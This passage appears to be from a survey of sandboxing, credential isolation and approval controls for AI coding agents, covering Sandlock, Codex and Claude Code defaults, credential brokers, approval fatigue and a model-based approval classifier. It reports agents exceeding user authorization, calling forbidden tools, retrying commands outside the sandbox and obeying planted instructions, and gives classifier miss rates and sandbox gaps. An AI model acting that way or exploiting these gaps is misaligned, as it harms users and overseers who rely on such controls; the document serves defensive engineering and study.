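Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up left the user with an agent that couldn't respond. Anthropic moved the harness out and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

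### Sandlock: rules in the kernel and decisions outside it

Process sandboxes start quickly, but their rules are usually fixed before the command runs. This is awkward for agents because, for example, installing a package needs network access and the test that runs afterwards often doesn't, but a single fixed policy has to allow network access for both. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux process sandbox that tries to solve this without administrator rights or container images.

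Sandlock passes rules that can be settled before the command runs, such as which folders it may read, to Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other rules depend on details that appear only when the command makes a particular call, such as the address it is trying to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or performs it on the command's behalf.

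While a call is paused for checking, the address it will connect to sits in the command's own memory, where another part of the command could change it after the supervisor checks it and before the kernel uses it. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to open the connection itself. When a command starts a new program, the supervisor can also examine the program's arguments. It first freezes every process that could change them, and refuses the call if it cannot.

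Software that embeds Sandlock can use these pauses to tighten the policy during a run, for instance by withdrawing network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name and arguments are only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool. Containment has to come from the rules on files and connections.

The supervisor can also check the method, host and path of a web request. For the issue comment, a rule could permit posting to issue 745 and nothing else on the tracker, which is much closer to least privilege than allowing the whole domain. When the traffic is encrypted, as it normally is, the check works only if the command accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read it.

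Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different limits, with pipes carrying each stage's output to the next. The stage that reads strangers' text might have no network access, while the stage with network access never reads that text directly. An instruction planted in the text then can't make the first stage send data over the network. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but not what the pipe carries, so a compromised stage can still influence the next one. They add that the developer has to choose a sensible division. In the issue example, the stage that reads the test file could be cut off from the tracker, but it would still have to pass on some account of the fix, which could include the customer's name.

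In Wang and Zheng's measurements on one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. They also ran ten fixed checks of whether Sandlock enforced its policy, such as allowing reads inside the permitted folders and refusing reads outside them, and it passed all ten. These checks show that the basic rules work, but they were not attempts to break the sandbox, and Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary.

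Sandlock depends on the kernel, the supervisor and the software that embeds it being trustworthy. It does not protect against kernel bugs, hidden channels, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, or deliberate attempts to exhaust kernel resources. Like Kairos, it can hold back file changes until someone accepts or discards them, but it can't yet do this for network requests. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine rather than Sandlock where hostile customers share a machine.

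### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Few users write a policy of their own, so the defaults matter a great deal. The vendors' documentation gives them as follows, with Claude Code's as of May 2026:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On in the default permissions mode | Off until the user enables it |
| Reading | Whatever the user can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders |
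| Writing | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected ones such as `.git` | The working folder and its subfolders |
| Network | Off | Approved domains only, with a prompt for new ones |
| If the system can't provide the sandbox | Refuses policies that it can't enforce | Shows a warning and runs the command without a sandbox |

The last row is easy to overlook. If bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without a sandbox, so a user who misses the warning would wrongly believe that one was in force. A setting intended for organizations that require sandboxing makes Claude Code stop instead.

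Neither default restricts reading much. OpenAI explains that compilers and build tools depend on files scattered outside the repository, so a stricter rule would break many ordinary workflows. Both vendors rely on the network limit to stop a command from sending what it reads off the machine. Anthropic stresses that file and network limits depend on each other, because a command that could change system files might use them to gain network access.

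Documentation describes what a vendor intends the sandbox to do, which may differ from what it does in a given version on a given machine. The details also change quickly. OpenAI still labels its permission profiles as beta, and a late-2025 description of the Linux sandbox is already out of date. Developers can check some of the behavior themselves, because Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and Anthropic has published the source code of its own sandbox. For example, trying to write a file to the home folder from inside the sandbox takes a few seconds and shows whether the rule on writing there works.

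### A policy for the issue comment

The file and network rules from the opening example can be written as a Codex permission profile. The format comes from OpenAI's *Permissions*, and `tracker.example` stands for the company's issue tracker:

```toml
default_permissions = "issue-comment"

[permissions.issue-comment]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.issue-comment.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
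":tmpdir" = "deny"
":slash_tmp" = "deny"

[permissions.issue-comment.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.issue-comment.network.domains]
"tracker.example" = "allow"
```

The profile extends the built-in workspace profile, which makes the repository writable but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. It blocks access to the temporary folders and the rest of the disk, except for a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. The repository stays writable because more specific rules override broader ones. A domain rule limits network access to one destination. Without it, `enabled = true` would give commands unrestricted network access.

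This profile is stricter than the default and might need adjusting. Many test runners write temporary files, and Wang and Zheng found that granting access to temporary folders was the main change that common build tools needed. A tool installed in the developer's home folder would also need its own line. The tracker is on the list only so that a command can read the issue, so if an MCP server handles all contact with the tracker, the developer can turn off the network for commands. The profile doesn't apply to the MCP server, so the tool that posts the comment needs a separate rule.

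If the kernel and the proxy work as designed, no process in the test run can change a file outside the repository, read the developer's login key, or connect to any host except the tracker. This is the conditional guarantee from security theory, applied to particular files and hosts.

The sandbox meets two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor reasonably well, because the kernel handles every system call and no call lets a confined process lift its limits. Protecting `.codex` also keeps the command from loosening the policy for the next session. However, the Linux kernel doesn't meet the requirement of small size, because it has many millions of lines of code.

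### Effects that remain possible

The vendors are fairly open about what their sandboxes don't prevent. OpenAI says its default profile may leave sensitive files elsewhere on the computer readable, including configuration files that contain access keys. The network limit stops a command from uploading a key directly, but the harness adds the command's output to the prompt. If a test prints a key, the key therefore reaches the company that hosts the model, and the model could repeat it in a comment. The stricter profile described above removes most of this risk by blocking access to the rest of the disk.

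No profile that lets the agent do its work can fully protect the folder it works in. Anthropic says a compromised agent in Cowork could still damage files in the workspace. Cowork limits this somewhat by offering to mount a folder as read-only, or as writable without permission to delete. In Codex, the read-only `.git` folder protects the project's commit history, so a developer can recover earlier committed versions of a file but not uncommitted work.

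Files that an agent changes in the workspace can also have effects after the sandbox has ended. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter that many projects install inside the repository. An agent could insert malicious code into that copy. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. The sandbox would not block the agent's edit, because the agent was allowed to change that file.

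The same applies to anything in the repository that trusted software later runs, including build scripts and extensions the editor loads automatically. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them, which helps with source code. The altered copy of Prettier probably wouldn't appear in that review, because developers usually tell Git to ignore the folder where such packages are stored. A tool that holds back all file changes, as Sandlock can, would at least record the alteration, but somebody would still have to notice one changed line among thousands of files they don't normally read.

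The software that enforces the limits can also have bugs. Zed's developers mention past bugs in operating systems' security features and a possible weakness in their own sandbox. When a project is stored on a Windows drive and commands run in Windows Subsystem for Linux, Zed cannot guarantee that a path keeps referring to the file the user approved. The developers tried to exploit this and failed, but they warn users because they found no documentation that rules it out.

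Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy it had written itself. This suggests that newly written parts deserve more suspicion than the kernel or the hypervisor. Anthropic advises preferring components that attackers have been testing for years. That is hard to do for the egress proxy, since Codex and Claude Code each come with their own.

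## Clean environments and credentials

A process can read its environment variables even in a strict sandbox, because they are already in its memory when it starts. Keeping a key out of a test run therefore requires removing it from the environment before the run begins.

### From the shell to the test run

Suppose the developer's shell start-up file sets `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, part of a login for Amazon's cloud. Every new terminal runs that file, so a harness started from a terminal gets a copy of the key. The key then passes automatically to the test runner and every library it loads, even though fixing the test doesn't require it.

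A child process gets its own copy of the environment (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*), so Codex and Claude Code can drop the key from the test run's copy while the harness keeps its own. A wrapper can also clean the environment before the harness starts. This also removes the key from the environment of Claude Code's hooks and local MCP servers, which Anthropic notes run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If the harness needs that key to reach the model, it then has to log in another way, such as with a credential file.

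### Removing secrets or listing what may pass

The obvious way to clean an environment is to remove the variables that look like secrets. OpenAI described a filter of this kind for Codex, which by default removed any variable whose name contained KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The alternative is to start with nothing and add only variables on a short list. Here is what the test run would receive under each method:

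| Variable | Contents | Filter on KEY, SECRET and TOKEN | List of PATH, HOME and LANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | Passes | Passes |
| `GH_TOKEN` | A login token for GitHub | Removed | Left out |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Part of a cloud login | Removed | Left out |
| `DATABASE_URL` | A database's address, including the password | Passes | Left out |
| `JAVA_HOME` | The folder that holds the Java tools | Passes | Left out |

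The filter misses `DATABASE_URL` because the name doesn't indicate that the value contains a password. A developer could add DATABASE to the filter, but the next secret may have another unexpected name. The test run receives every inherited variable that the filter doesn't remove, so this approach is safe only if the filter catches every secret, even one that an installer adds next month. With a list of permitted names, the test run receives only the inherited variables on the list, so a new secret stays out unless someone permits it.

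The permitted list leaves out `JAVA_HOME`, which the tests may need. This is easier to correct than a filter that misses a password, because the developer sees the tests fail and can add the name, while the missed password causes no error.

An allowlist of environment variables still filters by name and doesn't check values. Some company networks require programs to use a proxy, and the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable can contain a user name and password as well as the proxy's address. A developer who allows this variable so that tests can download a package also gives the subprocess any password in it.

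Codex supports both methods, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows a setting that passes only `PATH` and `HOME`. Codex at first gave subprocesses a small core set of variables by default, but OpenAI later changed the default to the full environment, so a developer who wants a short list should set it explicitly. The two methods can also conflict. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, gives the example of a command that needs a token for Sentry, an error-tracking service. The automatic filter would remove `SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN` even if it is on the permitted list, so the user has to turn the filter off, which leaves the permitted list as the only protection for the other keys.

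Claude Code's sandbox settings remove only the environment variables that the user names, because Anthropic provides no built-in list. This removal applies only to sandboxed shell commands, but a separate setting strips credentials from all subprocesses.

### The Apache Magpie set-up

Apache Magpie is a set of tools from the Apache Software Foundation for maintaining code repositories with the help of agents. Some of the foundation's projects handle reports of undisclosed security flaws. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) proposed a set-up for running agents on such material, and Magpie now includes an implementation with tests. The set-up is meant to stop an agent from reading a password file to save the user a step or obeying a planted request for cloud keys, and to stop a subprocess from inheriting a key from the developer's shell.

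The set-up begins with a wrapper that launches the harness through `env -i`, a standard command that starts a program with an empty environment. The wrapper then adds back a short list of variables, such as the home folder, the user name, and the terminal and language settings. If a session needs a credential, the developer permits it by name at launch, for that session only. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* warns that the harness can then use the credential, so this is an exception to the clean environment and not a secret store. Potiuk acknowledges that work that relied on an inherited key stops until the developer notices and permits the key.

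The wrapper is the first of four layers:

| Layer | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Clean environment | Subprocesses inheriting keys from the developer's shell |
| File sandbox | Shell commands reading files outside the project |
| Tool permissions | The agent's own file tools reading credential files, and certain commands such as cloud tools |
| Forced confirmation | Changes visible to other people, such as an issue comment, without a person's approval |

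Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains why both middle layers are necessary. Claude Code's file-reading tool runs in the harness, outside the sandbox, so hiding a credential file from shell commands doesn't hide it from that tool. In the issue example, only the last layer would have interrupted the comment, by showing it to a person first.

Magpie's settings also name ten environment variables that Claude Code removes from sandboxed commands. The wrapper has usually removed them already, but the setting matters when the developer has permitted `GH_TOKEN` for a session. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, runs outside the sandbox in this set-up and can use the token, while a sandboxed test run never receives it.

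The project lists three cases that the set-up does not defend against. In the first, an attacker plants instructions and knows that the project's own files contain a secret. In the second, traffic leaves through an allowed host but is meant for a different one. In the third, the user has installed a malicious MCP server for all projects, so its tools and tokens carry over into every session.

These are the developers' own descriptions and tests, and they don't show how well the set-up would withstand a determined attacker. Users can run basic checks, such as printing `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` inside a session to confirm that it is empty. Potiuk recommends repeating such checks after every Claude Code upgrade.

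### Authority that a clean environment leaves

Emptying the environment doesn't change the user account a process runs under, so the process may still reach credentials that user has stored elsewhere. Many tools, including Amazon's command-line tool, read keys from files in the home folder when they find none in the environment. Amazon's tool finds the folder through `HOME`, which nearly every list of permitted variables includes. File isolation has to hide these key files. Operating systems also have keychains, which store encrypted passwords and release them to programs the logged-in user runs. Apache Magpie runs `gh` outside its sandbox because the sandbox blocks access to the keychain.

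An SSH agent is a background program that holds a private login key and signs with it on request, so other programs can log in to servers without reading the key. Programs reach the SSH agent through a socket whose location is in the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which Magpie's wrapper passes on. Magpie's settings for Claude Code ask the user before a push, which sends commits to a shared repository, but the wrapper also launches LLM agents without this confirmation step. Those agents could push with the developer's key unless they ask on their own.

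Potiuk describes an optional protection in which the keys are kept on a hardware device that signs a commit only after someone touches it. One touch allows further signatures for 15 seconds. Potiuk deliberately doesn't require a touch for most logins, because the majority only fetch code and people would soon touch the device without thinking.

A subprocess also inherits any open files and connections that the harness hasn't marked for closing. If the harness has already logged in to a database, a subprocess could use that open connection without knowing the password. Only the harness's developers can readily fix this, by marking such connections for closing.

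On a cloud server, programs can often obtain temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed local address, usually 169.254.169.254. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve only to this address. If a command uses the IP address directly, the ordinary allowlist and the session's permission mode determine whether the request is allowed.

The project may contain secrets too. NVIDIA notes that workspaces often include `.env` files, where developers store settings and access tokens. Magpie doesn't allow the agent's file tools to read these files. But if a secret is in an issue or an ordinary source file, no layer can keep it from the model once the agent has read the text.

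The last source of authority is the credential that the task needs. The agent can't post a comment without logging in to the issue tracker, so removing every credential would also stop it from doing the job.

### How a credential broker works

For deployments that need more protection, Anthropic suggests keeping credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent. A credential broker makes this workable. Nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, includes one, and Help Net Security's *Nono* describes it with quotations from the tool's creator, Luke Hinds. Nono gives a tool a "phantom" key, a stand-in for the real credential. With a broker like this, posting the comment would go as follows:

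1. The developer stores the tracker's token in the keychain and configures the broker to use it only for the tracker.
2. The posting tool starts in a sandbox with a stand-in key.
3. The tool writes its request as usual, with the stand-in where the token belongs. The request can leave the sandbox only through the broker.
4. The broker checks the destination, fetches the real token and puts it in place of the stand-in.
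5. The broker sends the request to the tracker and passes the reply back to the tool.

In Nono, the tool's authority ends when the call finishes, so a later call can't reuse it. If the stand-in credential appears in a log or in the comment, someone who finds it there can't use it to log in to the tracker.

Claude Code has a similar feature, which Anthropic calls masking. Its proxy has to decrypt traffic to find the placeholder, and by default it doesn't. Unless the user turns decryption on, the placeholder reaches the service and the login fails, but the key stays secret. Two other defaults are less safe. If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a masked key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every host on the allowlist. If the user gives a pattern to mask a secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the real file.

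Substitution alone doesn't work for Amazon's cloud, because its tools never send the secret key. They use it to sign the contents of the request, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy therefore recognizes the placeholder for the key's identifier and signs the request again with the real identifier and secret key. It can't re-sign some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and it makes those fail.

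A broker can also check what a request would do. In the web version of Claude Code, the Git client has only a limited credential for the broker. According to Anthropic, the broker verifies that credential and checks the operation, for example that it pushes only to the configured branch, before attaching the real GitHub token.

How long a credential lasts is a separate choice from who holds it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends never giving an agent a long-lived secret. If a token valid for ten minutes ends up in a public comment, someone who finds it an hour later can't use it, although a program that watches for leaked tokens might use it within seconds. Thakker warns that an agent with a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new short-lived tokens, effectively has a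 long-lived secret. He also suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, so a copy won't work elsewhere. In his view, the strongest arrangement is a broker that obtains a short-lived credential for each call.

### Using a secret without seeing it

A broker can guarantee that the agent does not leak the token itself. Suppose the same task runs twice with a different token in the broker each time, and both tokens are valid for the same account. As long as the tracker never includes the token in a reply, the agent receives the same information in both runs, so nothing it writes can reveal which token the broker held. Information flow is defined by this kind of comparison between two runs. The guarantee holds without a monitor reading the agent's comment.

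The same method wouldn't have protected the customer's name, because the agent has to read the test file containing it to fix the bug. The agent needs the token only so that the tracker accepts its comment, which it can do without seeing the token itself.

The agent can still ask the broker to use the token. Thakker describes a broker that attaches credentials to every request as "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The broker has authority that the agent lacks and uses it on request, much as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file. A broker that holds credentials for several services concentrates their authority in one place. If the broker uses one credential for all agents, the logs can't show which agent did what.

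Thakker also objects that a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. This objection seems to apply to Claude Code's proxy, which runs on the developer's computer. The sandbox separates the agent from the secret there, so the broker protects the secret only as well as the sandbox does. Without a sandbox, the agent might be able to read the secret wherever the broker stores it.

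Thakker still recommends brokers, provided that each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and a fixed list of destinations. When an agent works for one person, each request should carry both identities, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. If a developer may comment on and delete issues but the agent may only comment, the agent can't delete an issue on the developer's behalf. Permissions can also separate the steps of a job. An agent might be allowed to propose a change to a company's servers, but applying the change would require the same review as a person's proposal.

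These measures deal with much of the confused deputy problem, but they don't stop a harmful request that both the agent and the user are allowed to make. Thakker concedes that neither brokers nor short-lived tokens stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. In the issue comment example, the agent, the developer and the destination would all be correct, so the broker would attach the token to a comment that names the customer. Thakker proposes that an agent that has read untrusted content should need a person's approval before it sends data out. The issue contains text from strangers, so under that rule the developer would have seen the comment before it was posted.

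## Tool permissions and approval prompts

Requiring a person's approval before an agent sends data out works only if something can pause the call and prompt the person. In coding agents, the harness's tool permissions do this.

### How the harness evaluates rules

A developer using Claude Code might write the rules below for the issue-comment task. In this example, `npm test` runs the tests and an MCP server named `tracker` connects to the issue tracker.

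```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["WebFetch", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"],
    "ask": ["mcp__tracker__add_comment"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "mcp__tracker__get_issue"]
  }
}
```

The harness compares each call with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. The agent can therefore run the tests and read the issue without interruption, but it needs the developer's approval to post a comment. If a call matches no rule, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. Manual mode asks by default, but Claude Code still runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, without a prompt.

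In Claude Code, a narrow rule doesn't override a broad one. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud tool also blocks a harmless listing command that another rule allows. Rules that look the same can have different effects in other products. Docker's permission system for agents checks allow rules before ask rules, so a call that matches both runs without a prompt, whereas Claude Code would ask. In Codex, according to OpenAI, a rule for a specific folder overrides the rule for the folder that contains it, so a profile can deny access to `Documents` but allow access to one project inside it.

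Claude Code applies allow rules from a repository only after the user has trusted that folder. Deny and ask rules apply without this step, since they can only restrict the agent. A company can set managed rules that users and projects cannot override. However, Anthropic notes that on a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

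### Where a refusal takes effect

When `WebFetch` is denied by its bare name, the harness leaves the tool out of what the model receives, so the model normally never requests it. The rule on `~/.ssh`, the folder that usually holds login keys, leaves the file-reading tool available, but the harness refuses any call for a path in that folder. Hiding a tool avoids wasted attempts, but it also gives the model no sign that the action is off limits, so the model may look for another way to do the same thing.

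The harness allows or refuses a command before it starts, and the kernel enforces the sandbox while the command runs. A refusal in the harness prevents the whole command, but the harness can only base that decision on what the request shows. Suppose it allows a test run, and a library in that run then tries to open a login key. If the sandbox denies access to the key, the kernel refuses that one operation and the library receives an error. Any files the command has already deleted from the repository stay deleted.

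According to Anthropic, when the OS-level sandbox causes a command to fail in Claude Code, the model may retry the command outside the sandbox, subject to the ordinary permission check. A careless approval can therefore remove the sandbox for that command. Users and organizations can turn this option off.

The two layers in Claude Code cover different tools:

| Tool | Permission rules | Kernel sandbox, if enabled |
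|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Check the path | Doesn't apply |
| Shell commands | Check the command's text before it starts | Covers the command and every program it starts |
| MCP tools | Check the tool's name | Doesn't apply |

The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Users can also overestimate deny rules. Without a sandbox, a deny rule on a folder covers the built-in file tools and the shell's common file commands, but not a program that opens the file itself. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the denied paths to the sandbox's own limits, so the same rule also covers such programs. Codex divides its controls similarly.

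### What permission for a tool includes

An agent can cause any effect that at least one of its tools allows, so removing a tool reduces the agent's access only if the tool allows some effect that the remaining tools don't. A general shell running under the developer's account can do nearly everything that the file and web tools can. An agent that keeps such a shell therefore loses almost no access when its file-editing tool is removed, although the model may try different actions.

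Rules that match the text of commands don't solve this, because text patterns don't limit what a shell can do. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A sandbox does reduce E(shell). Once the kernel blocks shell commands from the network, the agent can post to the issue page only through the comment tool, which is subject to the ask rule. NVIDIA accordingly regards blocking particular commands as redundant where the operating system enforces limits, though still useful if the sandbox is misconfigured.

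A tool with a narrow name can still allow a wide range of actions. Permission to use a mail tool covers every recipient and every text, unless something checks the arguments. In Claude Code's settings files, a rule for an MCP tool can name only the tool, and the harness skips any rule that also specifies arguments. To limit comments to issue 745, the developer could write a hook that reads the arguments and refuses other issue numbers, or use a server whose comment tool has the number built in, though neither would restrict the comment's text.

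*Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's guide to permission settings, describes an uneven configuration for Claude Code. It lets the agent read Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking, but requires approval to send a message, because messages represent the user publicly and the user cannot edit or delete them afterwards. Yet it allows all shell commands except a few catastrophic deletions. The allowed commands include releasing software to customers, which the developer controls by habit instead of by a rule.

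### Approval prompts and what the usage data show

A fixed rule can't decide whether a particular comment is wise, so developers usually let a person decide on actions that are allowed but doubtful. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, it shows the command with a short description. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about such commands, switch to automatic approval, or refuse. A standing approval for a shell command applies to all later sessions in the repository, but a standing approval for file edits ends with the session.

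Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because the harness no longer needs approval for each command run inside it. Anthropic measured 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox, but only among its own staff.

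Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but someone who has run 750 sessions within a few months is an unusual user and may have worked that way from the start. Interrupting an agent can also stop a bad edit halfway, but it may come too late for a public comment that people have already read.

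None of these figures measures how many approvals were mistaken. If users approve a share a of all requests and should have refused a share d, the share they approve by mistake is between max(0, a + d − 1) and min(a, d). With a = 97% and d = 3%, that is between 0 and 3% of all requests, so users may have refused every bad request or none of them. The 84% is a count of missing prompts and doesn't show whether any of them would have stopped something harmful.

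Users' settings also hint that people find the prompts a burden. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### Testing people with a planted command

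To measure how often people approve requests they should reject, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so the researchers knew the right answer was to reject it. The command never ran.

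Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic approver blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the approver missed, so in this study, having a person review what the approver let through would have added little. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but it comes from the product's vendor, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Developers may be more careful with a company's repository. Still, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

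The prompts themselves may be one reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging commands by their consequences, using a system that can undo a command's changes if the approver blocks it.

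*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must check the agent's accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to while pursuing their own goal.

### Auto mode: a model as approver

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a language model. It became the starting mode on individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic describes how the original version sorted calls:

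1. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do calls that match the user's own allow rules. The harness sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since calls that match them would otherwise skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the developer can review them in version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and MCP tools, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the call.

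The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick pass that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in tool results away from it. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

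A blocked call doesn't end the session, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in all, the decision returns to the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary calls by its staff, on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Error | Quick pass alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
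| Overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system catches about 83% of overeager actions and misses about 17%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 250 ordinary calls would have one false alarm on average, which usually leads only to a retry. The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

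In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. *Ajar* (2026), an independent study of how much access such defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's message contained the instruction for it. Auto mode is designed to treat the user's words as authorization, so the classifier offers little protection against a user's own bad request.

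Later evaluations are favourable to auto mode but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

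Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without permission checks, so auto mode had little room to lower the rate. The comparison was clearer for Codex, whose automatic reviewer lowered the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model.

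For the issue comment, the classifier would receive the developer's request for a status comment and the full text of the agent's proposed comment. It would not receive the test file or any record of the promise, so it couldn't determine that the customer's name came from that file. Anthropic has since added rules about where confidential information may go, so the classifier might flag a customer's name on a public page, but it would have to infer from the name and the setting that the name is confidential.

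### Fewer and more specific confirmations

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for responding to approval fatigue by rationing people's attention, rather than by no longer asking them. Using a model of tiring reviewers, not an experiment with people, it finds that a harness that asks more often can be less safe. The refusal rates from the study of paid testers illustrate how. If a harness asks about everything and the dangerous command comes up after more than 50 other prompts, the user stops it about 5% of the time. If a harness asks rarely, users refuse 17% of the dangerous commands they are asked about, so even a harness that fails to ask about one in five would stop 0.8 × 17% ≈ 14%. Both results are poor, so a prompt shouldn't be the only protection against a destructive command.

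NVIDIA seems to recommend that a person approve every action that breaks the isolation rules. "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control," it writes, because an approval covers what the person saw, and the next connection to the same host may carry something else. Claude Code's standing approvals fall short of this advice.

NVIDIA's other recommendations keep such prompts infrequent, though. A company denylist blocks the most sensitive files whatever the user says, the agent works freely in its workspace except on configuration files, and specific rules permit known exceptions. A person reviews only the remaining actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, likewise suggests matching permissions to the risk of each action, and also proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

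People seem to engage with that kind of question. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different solution rather than a safety concern, but they show that users don't approve everything they are shown.

The rules at the start of this section follow the same approach. Ask rules still apply in auto mode, so the developer can leave the test run and the edits to automatic checks and confirm only the comment. The comment is one sentence on a public page, which is far easier to judge than a shell script. To catch the mistake, the developer still has to read the sentence and know that the company promised to keep the customer's name private.

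## Experiments on restricted agents

Since people approve nearly every request, a developer might instead use the model's instructions to list the tools the agent may use and forbid all others. This works only if the model complies, but it needs no extra software and interrupts nobody.

### Instructions compared with a filter

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared written instructions with a proxy that hides forbidden tools from the model. The test used 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, each labelled with a field such as payments or analytics. In each of the 200 tasks Uppala wrote, an agent assigned to one field received a request that called for a tool from another. For example, an analytics agent was asked to issue a refund. Some requests named the forbidden operation, while others hinted at it, claimed special authority or led up to it in steps. The model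 saw between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one of them.

These are the shares of tasks in which each model called a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

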